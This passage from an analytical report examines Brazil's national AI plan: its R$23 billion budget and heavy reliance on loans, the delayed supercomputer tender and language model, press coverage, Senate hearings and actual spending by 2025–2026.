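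The purchase then stalled. The foundation handling the tender for the LNCC moved the opening of bids from 8 October to 4 November, after the presidential runoff, as Queiroz (2026) reported in *Compra de supercomputador é adiada e pode avançar durante transição de governo*. On 29 October it cancelled the new date to revise the technical specifications. According to Queiroz (2026), in *Supercomputador de R$ 1 bilhão da IA brasileira pode ficar para 2027*, bidders will have 35 working days once the foundation republishes the tender, which makes a choice of supplier before 2027 unlikely. Delivery may take another 520 days. The machine could still arrive before the July text's deadline of mid-2029, but not in late 2027, the date the government had given in August.

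Queiroz also compared the tender documents and found that national production now counted for 20 percent of a bid's score and price for only 10 percent. Bidders can earn the production points by carrying out specified manufacturing steps in Brazil, which may create jobs and skills but does not give Brazil control over the design of the accelerators. The winner must also provide some computing capacity before the full machine is ready. The documents do not clearly require this capacity to be in Brazil, even though the project is meant to bring computing to Brazil.

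### The model, the chips and the cloud by late 2026

The Portuguese language model was due by the end of July 2025. In August 2026 the government still described a national model as a future project, now in partnership with the Chinese companies Huawei and iFlytek. Forum Macao's *Brazil announces partnership with Chinese companies to develop artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the National Education and Research Network, which connects Brazilian universities, would run the project from the state of Rio de Janeiro. Vilela said it would start in July 2027 and cost R$1.276 billion in public money over five years.

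Brazil may well gain from the partnership, which includes technology transfer, training and a "sovereign" set of software. The July text had promised a complete national software stack for AI in 12 months, for R$292.5 million, so the software was also late. The gain depends largely on whether Brazilian engineers can maintain and retrain the models without the Chinese companies.

The timetable for chips slipped much further. The Council had wanted accelerators within 24 months, by July 2026. The new plan is to develop chips with RISC-V, an open design standard that anyone can use without a licence. The Eldorado Institute in Campinas will lead the work with partners in Barcelona, and the government now expects it to take 10 to 15 years. This estimate is more believable, but it puts Brazilian chips well beyond the end of the AI plan in 2028.

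In August 2026, the Ministry of Management, Serpro, the development bank BNDES and the industrial development agency signed an agreement. It was meant to lay the groundwork for a national cloud, according to the ministry's *Acordo de Cooperação Técnica*. Lusa described the future service as a public-private partnership, whereas the Council had wanted only public bodies or state companies to manage the sovereign cloud. The national service and the sovereign cloud may turn out to be separate, since Serpro already had its government cloud and the deadline for moving classified data was not until 2027. Still, two years after Santos promised a sovereign cloud, the government was only preparing the wider alternative to foreign providers.

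With these projects, the government also changed what it meant by independence. It told Reuters in August 2026 that its strategy was "not to depend on a single company, technology or country". Buying from both the United States and China could give Brazil more bargaining power and some protection if one supplier withdrew. This is sensible for a country that cannot make its own advanced chips, but it is much less independence than Lula implied when he asked why Brazil should wait for other countries' AI.

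### The plan abroad

Lula also wanted to use the plan in diplomacy. Brazil held the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2024, and he was seeking basic global standards that would give many countries a say in who gets access to AI. His advisers saw a danger that a few states would gain a lasting advantage in AI, as they have in nuclear technology, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Brazilian President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva seeks to lead push*. In June 2024, Verdélio (2024) quoted him as saying that developing countries would remain trapped in dependence unless they added value to their natural resources. He made much the same argument about data in July.

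On the day of the handover, the Brazilian government wrote on its G20 website that the plan followed Brazil's G20 priorities and should guide its international action on technology regulation. The July text offers little such guidance. It would fund expert support in international debates but contains no rules for Brazil to propose. It is more useful as evidence that Brazil would share what it built, because the Council set aside R$50 million to open Brazilian AI infrastructure to other developing countries, with a target of 30 joint projects by 2028.

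The government intended to present the plan at the UN General Assembly in September 2024 and the G20 summit in Rio de Janeiro in November, according to the peq42 post. In his UN speech on 24 September, Lula warned of an "oligopoly of knowledge" in AI and of power concentrated in a few companies and even fewer countries. He called for AI that also reflected the Global South, and for international governance in which every state had a seat. Fernandes had told the Conference something similar in July.

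In July 2026, Brazil signed the founding document of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization. Vilela described its aim as global governance of AI through open-source models that any company or organisation can adopt. Open models could help Brazil build its own systems without a foreign licence, though it would still need chips to run them.

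## The R$23 billion, and how the press and politicians received it

Headlines from Reuters, La Nación and the government's G20 website all gave the plan's cost, about US$4 billion. More than half of the total, R$23.03 billion, was credit, which borrowers would have to repay.

In the July text, the Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia divided the total once by use and once by source.

| Use | R$ billion | Share |
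|---|---|---|
| Business innovation | 13.79 | 60% |
| Infrastructure and development | 5.79 | 25% |
| Public services | 1.76 | 8% |
| Training | 1.15 | 5% |
| Immediate-impact actions | 0.44 | 2% |
| Regulation and governance | 0.10 | 0.4% |

| Source | R$ billion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Credit (FNDCT, the development bank BNDES and others) | 12.72 | 55% |
| FNDCT grants | 5.57 | 24% |
| Federal budget | 2.90 | 13% |
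| Private sector | 1.06 | 5% |
| State companies | 0.43 | 2% |
| Other | 0.36 | 2% |

### Grants, budget lines and loans

Grants from the FNDCT, which recipients don't have to repay, were to fund most of the computing and research. These grants are fairly secure because Congress has barred the government from freezing the fund's money, but each year's investment plan for the fund still has to include them.

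The R$2.90 billion from the federal budget is a projection that must be confirmed in each year's budget and financial planning, according to a note on the Council's chart. A later government or Congress could cut it without changing the plan itself.

A loan costs the public much less than its face value because the state expects the money back. The state gives up some interest and takes the risk that the borrower will not repay. The government can decide on its own to buy a supercomputer, but it can lend for AI projects only if companies want to borrow.

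Two state companies, Serpro and Dataprev, were due to pay for the R$1 billion sovereign cloud, but in the second table all state companies together provide only R$0.43 billion. The Council probably counted most of the cloud as federal budget money, because the actions assigned to ministries and research agencies add up to less than R$2.90 billion without it. If so, the cloud also depended on the yearly confirmation.

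Fernandes told senators in October 2025 that, at the request of the office of the president's chief of staff, the plan included only confirmed sources of funding (Senado Federal). This overstates how certain the budget line was, given the Council's own note. It also overstates how certain the loans were, since a bank can set money aside for AI but cannot confirm in advance that companies will borrow it.

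### The R$9.1 billion action

Action 48, "AI solutions for the missions of Nova Indústria Brasil", makes up 40 percent of the plan's R$23 billion. It was to finance at least 500 industrial AI projects by 2028 with R$9.1 billion, all of it in loans from the FNDCT and BNDES. That is more than the FNDCT grants and the federal budget money combined.

The Council defined the action as directing money from two existing programmes, Plano Mais Produção and Mais Inovação, towards AI. Plano Mais Produção is the financial arm of the industrial policy. The *Plano Participativo pelo Brasil pelos Brasileiros*, a set of pro-government programme guidelines for 2027 to 2030, puts Plano Mais Produção's total at R$713 billion by the end of 2026. The AI loans are little more than 1 percent of that total.

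If borrowers paid five percentage points less than the state's own cost of borrowing, lending the whole R$9.1 billion for a year would cost the public about R$455 million in interest, plus any defaults. That is a real subsidy, and cheap credit can lead a manufacturer to try something it would otherwise put off. But the headline total adds the R$9.1 billion in loans to R$1.8 billion for a supercomputer, which makes the plan look much more expensive than it was likely to be.

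A second large action, R$2.3 billion for data centres, also consists entirely of loans. Together the two actions account for about 90 percent of the plan's credit. Some of the remaining credit was for the R$1.1 billion Portuguese language model and datasets, a symbol of sovereignty. The Council wanted to pay for these with a mixture of grants, loans and company money, so they depended partly on someone being willing to borrow.

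### How much was new money

The July text does not separate new money from old, so readers cannot calculate exactly how much was new. According to the Council, at least the R$9.1 billion came from existing programmes. Many of the immediate-impact actions were already under way, and the R$667 million for AI suppliers was partly an expansion of existing work by Embrapii.

Redirecting money is still a policy choice, and the FNDCT had more to direct than in earlier years. Fernandes said there would have been no AI plan if Congress had not protected the fund. He also said about two-thirds of the R$23 billion came from it. Grants account for only 24 percent, so for that to be true, the fund would have to supply about R$9.8 billion of the R$12.72 billion in credit. That is possible, but the Council did not show how the credit was split between the fund and BNDES.

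The R$1.06 billion in private investment probably understates what Brazilian companies meant to spend on AI. Fernandes said the drafters had wanted to include companies' investment plans, but businesses resisted disclosing the amounts.

### The comparison with other countries

Luciana Santos told senators in September 2024 that Brazil was investing as much as several European countries, or more, excluding China and the United States from the comparison. Fernandes made the same comparison a year later and added the European Union as a whole. Both drew on a page headed "public investments in AI in the world" in the July text. The yearly averages below are that page's totals divided by the periods given.

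| Country or bloc | R$ billion | Period | R$ billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 63 | 2021–2024 | 15.8 |
| Germany | 29 | 7 years | 4.1 |
| European Union | 16 | 2024–2027 | 4.0 |
| United Kingdom | 18 | 10 years | 1.8 |
| Italy | 6 | 5 years | 1.2 |
| Brazil, whole plan | 23.03 | 2024–2028 | 4.6 |
| Brazil, without loans or private money | 9.25 | 2024–2028 | 1.9 |

Brazil is slightly ahead of Germany if the loans are counted, but without them it is level with the United Kingdom and spends less than half as much as Germany. The comparison without loans may be unfair to Brazil, because the Council did not say whether the European totals also include loans or private money.

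The kinds of spending also differ. The American figure covers research and development, the Italian one covers start-ups and access to supercomputers, and the British one includes an AI safety institute. China's R$306 billion is for data centres in a single year, and the Council did not show that all of it was public money. France's R$14 billion runs until 2030 but has no starting date, so its yearly average can't be calculated. None of the figures is adjusted for the size of the economy. The ministers' claim that Brazil was in Europe's range is only loosely defensible, and it depends heavily on counting the loans.

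### The first coverage

Benedito, writing for Reuters, called the plan a proposal in her first sentence and led with the sum, which she converted to US$4.07 billion. She cited the government as saying the money "will be disbursed" from 2024 to 2028. She gave the main uses of the money but not its sources, so a reader could easily have taken all R$23 billion for public spending. She quoted only Lula. She did point out that many of the quick projects were for customer service and other routine operations, a useful detail that the speeches had left out.

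La Nación also called the plan a proposal, under a headline about Brazil's intention to invest US$4 billion. But the peq42 blog wrote in its title that the government was going "to spend" R$23 billion. Correio Braziliense asked Santos about public services, jobs and regulation.

The technical coverage, from UOL, peq42 and The Next Platform, reasonably concentrated on the supercomputer, since a world ranking is easy to check. But the machine was only 8 percent of the budget, while the industrial loans were five times that amount.

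Scientific and university associations mostly welcomed the draft plan when the Council met to discuss it on 23 July. They had seats on the Council and had sent in proposals, so their approval is weaker evidence of the plan's quality than praise from outsiders would be. The industry representatives at that meeting were in much the same position.

### The Senate hearing of 4 September 2024

Five weeks after the launch, Santos appeared before the Senate science committee at the request of Izalci Lucas, of the opposition Liberal Party (PL), and Fernando Dueire, of the centrist MDB. The hearing lasted an hour and a half and also covered Conecta e Capacita, her ministry's programme for internet access and digital training.

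According to the Senado Federal transcript, Izalci asked how the government would reconcile data sovereignty with the efficiency and scale of existing cloud services. Santos replied that Serpro and Dataprev already had sovereign clouds and would receive R$1 billion to expand them. He said they would add data from the labour ministry and from Embrapa, the agricultural research company, so that Brazil would not depend on big technology companies.

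She addressed sovereignty but said little about efficiency. She did not compare the cost or performance of a state cloud with a commercial one, or say whether agencies could still use commercial services for less sensitive work. Izalci did not press her. He agreed that the government should unify public data, complaining that a state's education department and its audit court could give different figures for the same thing.

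He also asked how Conecta e Capacita would reach older people and those with little schooling. Santos mentioned digital literacy, school laboratories and courses, most of them for the young. He worried most about regulating AI early, which he thought could hold back innovation in a field Brazil barely knew. He ended by congratulating her and offering to help.

The other senators were friendlier still. Dueire praised Conecta e Capacita and asked about Ceitec, the state chipmaker that the previous government had tried to close. Santos said it would receive R$220 million and make chips of medium complexity for electric vehicles and renewable energy. It did not intend to make the most complex chips, so it could not be an early maker of the AI accelerators in the plan. Teresa Leitão, of Lula's Workers' Party (PT), supported the regulation axis and said someone had used AI to fake her voice in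 her last campaign. She also wanted better training for teachers. The chair, Soraya Thronicke of Podemos, took a similar view of regulation and asked for the internet programme to include her state, Mato Grosso do Sul.

No senator asked how the government would pay for the R$23 billion. Santos volunteered that half of it was credit from BNDES and Finep, which runs the FNDCT's loans, and nobody followed this up. She also said the funding sources were already provided for, but didn't mention that the budget money needed confirmation every year. The committee did not correct her when she gave R$1 billion for the supercomputer and R$1.5 billion for training, although the figures in the July text were R$1.8 billion and R$1.15 billion.

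### The party-political argument

The October 2025 hearing showed little opposition to spending public money on AI. Marcos Pontes, the PL senator and former science minister who chaired it, congratulated Fernandes on the results and argued that the government should keep releasing the FNDCT's money in full.

Pontes, an opposition politician, was more demanding. In his evaluation of Brazil's AI policy, received by the committee on 8 December 2025, he took the R$23 billion as a sign that the state recognised the importance of AI, but wrote that the plan's success would depend on turning its guidelines into measurable and transparent results (Senado Federal).

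The government's supporters made a more partisan argument in the *Plano Participativo pelo Brasil pelos Brasileiros*, contrasting the R$23 billion with the 2021 AI strategy of Jair Bolsonaro's government. They said the earlier strategy had no budget or binding timetable and had produced no national AI laboratory in four years. The budget comparison is useful, since the newer plan gives a budget for every action, but the criticism of results is less fair. Caetano Penna, a director of the centre that gave the AI plan technical support, told senators in October 2025 that the old strategy's main achievement was a network of applied AI research centres, 11 of them already operating. The network is a substantial result, even though it is not a single national laboratory.

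### What the government had spent by late 2025

The largest spending figure in the 2025 accounts is R$5.7 billion, for loans to companies. In slides from August 2025, Valadares described it as money already disbursed to 787 projects, all through Finep and the FNDCT. In October, Fernandes gave senators the same total but split it between R$4.5 billion for 596 Finep projects up to July and R$1.2 billion for 12 BNDES projects. The two accounts conflict on who lent the money. Fernandes also called the amounts investments, which could include loans signed but not yet paid out.

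Some of the lending predated the plan. Marconi Viana, a BNDES manager, told the October hearing that the bank had financed 14 operations worth about R$1.47 billion since January 2023, 19 months before the launch. He included projects that used AI in some way, either in production or in the final product, so a large factory investment could count even if AI was only a small part of it.

The project count raises the same doubt. Action 48 had a target of 500 projects by 2028, and Finep alone passed that within a year. Either demand was far stronger than the Council expected, or the government was counting loans it would have made anyway. Cheap innovation credit was clearly popular before the AI plan. Santos had told senators that companies signed R$7 billion in FNDCT loan contracts in 2023, when the fund had offered R$5 billion.

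Grants moved more slowly. The two accounts give these amounts:

- R$125 million for research projects from CNPq, the federal research council
- R$102 million in FNDCT money for Embrapii's AI projects
- R$100 million to integrate public databases
- R$98 million for national research institutes working on AI
- R$74.7 million for companies developing AI for public bodies, of which Finep had paid out R$40.5 million
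- R$52 million for AI research infrastructure

These come to about R$550 million, a tenth of the R$5.57 billion in planned FNDCT grants. The list is incomplete, because officials gave no amounts for some scholarships and company grants, and it mixes commitments with payments. Some of the money was not new. The CNPq figure is the AI share of two general research competitions, in which AI projects made up 8 percent of the proposals. Valadares listed three rounds of Finep's calls for AI in public bodies among the new plan's deliveries, but Penna credited those calls to the 2021 strategy.

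According to Valadares, the government had delivered or started 31 percent of the plan's actions by August 2025 and would launch another 48 percent by the end of the year. The Portuguese language models, the national software stack and the high-speed links between supercomputers were still waiting for approval of the FNDCT's annual investment plan. Progress did not always depend on large sums. The education ministry reported 8,104 new places, including those at private institutions, on AI and related degree courses in 2024 alone, against a target of 5,000 in three years.

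The same slides contain two totals for the plan. The chart of sources still has R$23.03 billion for 2024 to 2028, but the table of uses has R$23.23 billion for 2025 to 2029. The extra R$200 million is all in public services, which rose from R$1.76 billion to R$1.96 billion while the number of actions fell from 19 to 13. That would leave 48 structuring actions, although Valadares still gave the total as 54. Another slide puts business innovation at R$14.7 billion, but its two programmes add up to R$13.8 billion. The R$23.23 billion looks like a partial revision, and Fernandes went back to the original figures in October.

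In 2026, the plan's supporters were still citing R$23 billion as the planned sum. Two of the largest infrastructure projects, the supercomputer and the language model, had been due to receive R$2.9 billion together, half of the plan's infrastructure budget. By late 2026, the government had not yet bought the supercomputer or started work on the language model.
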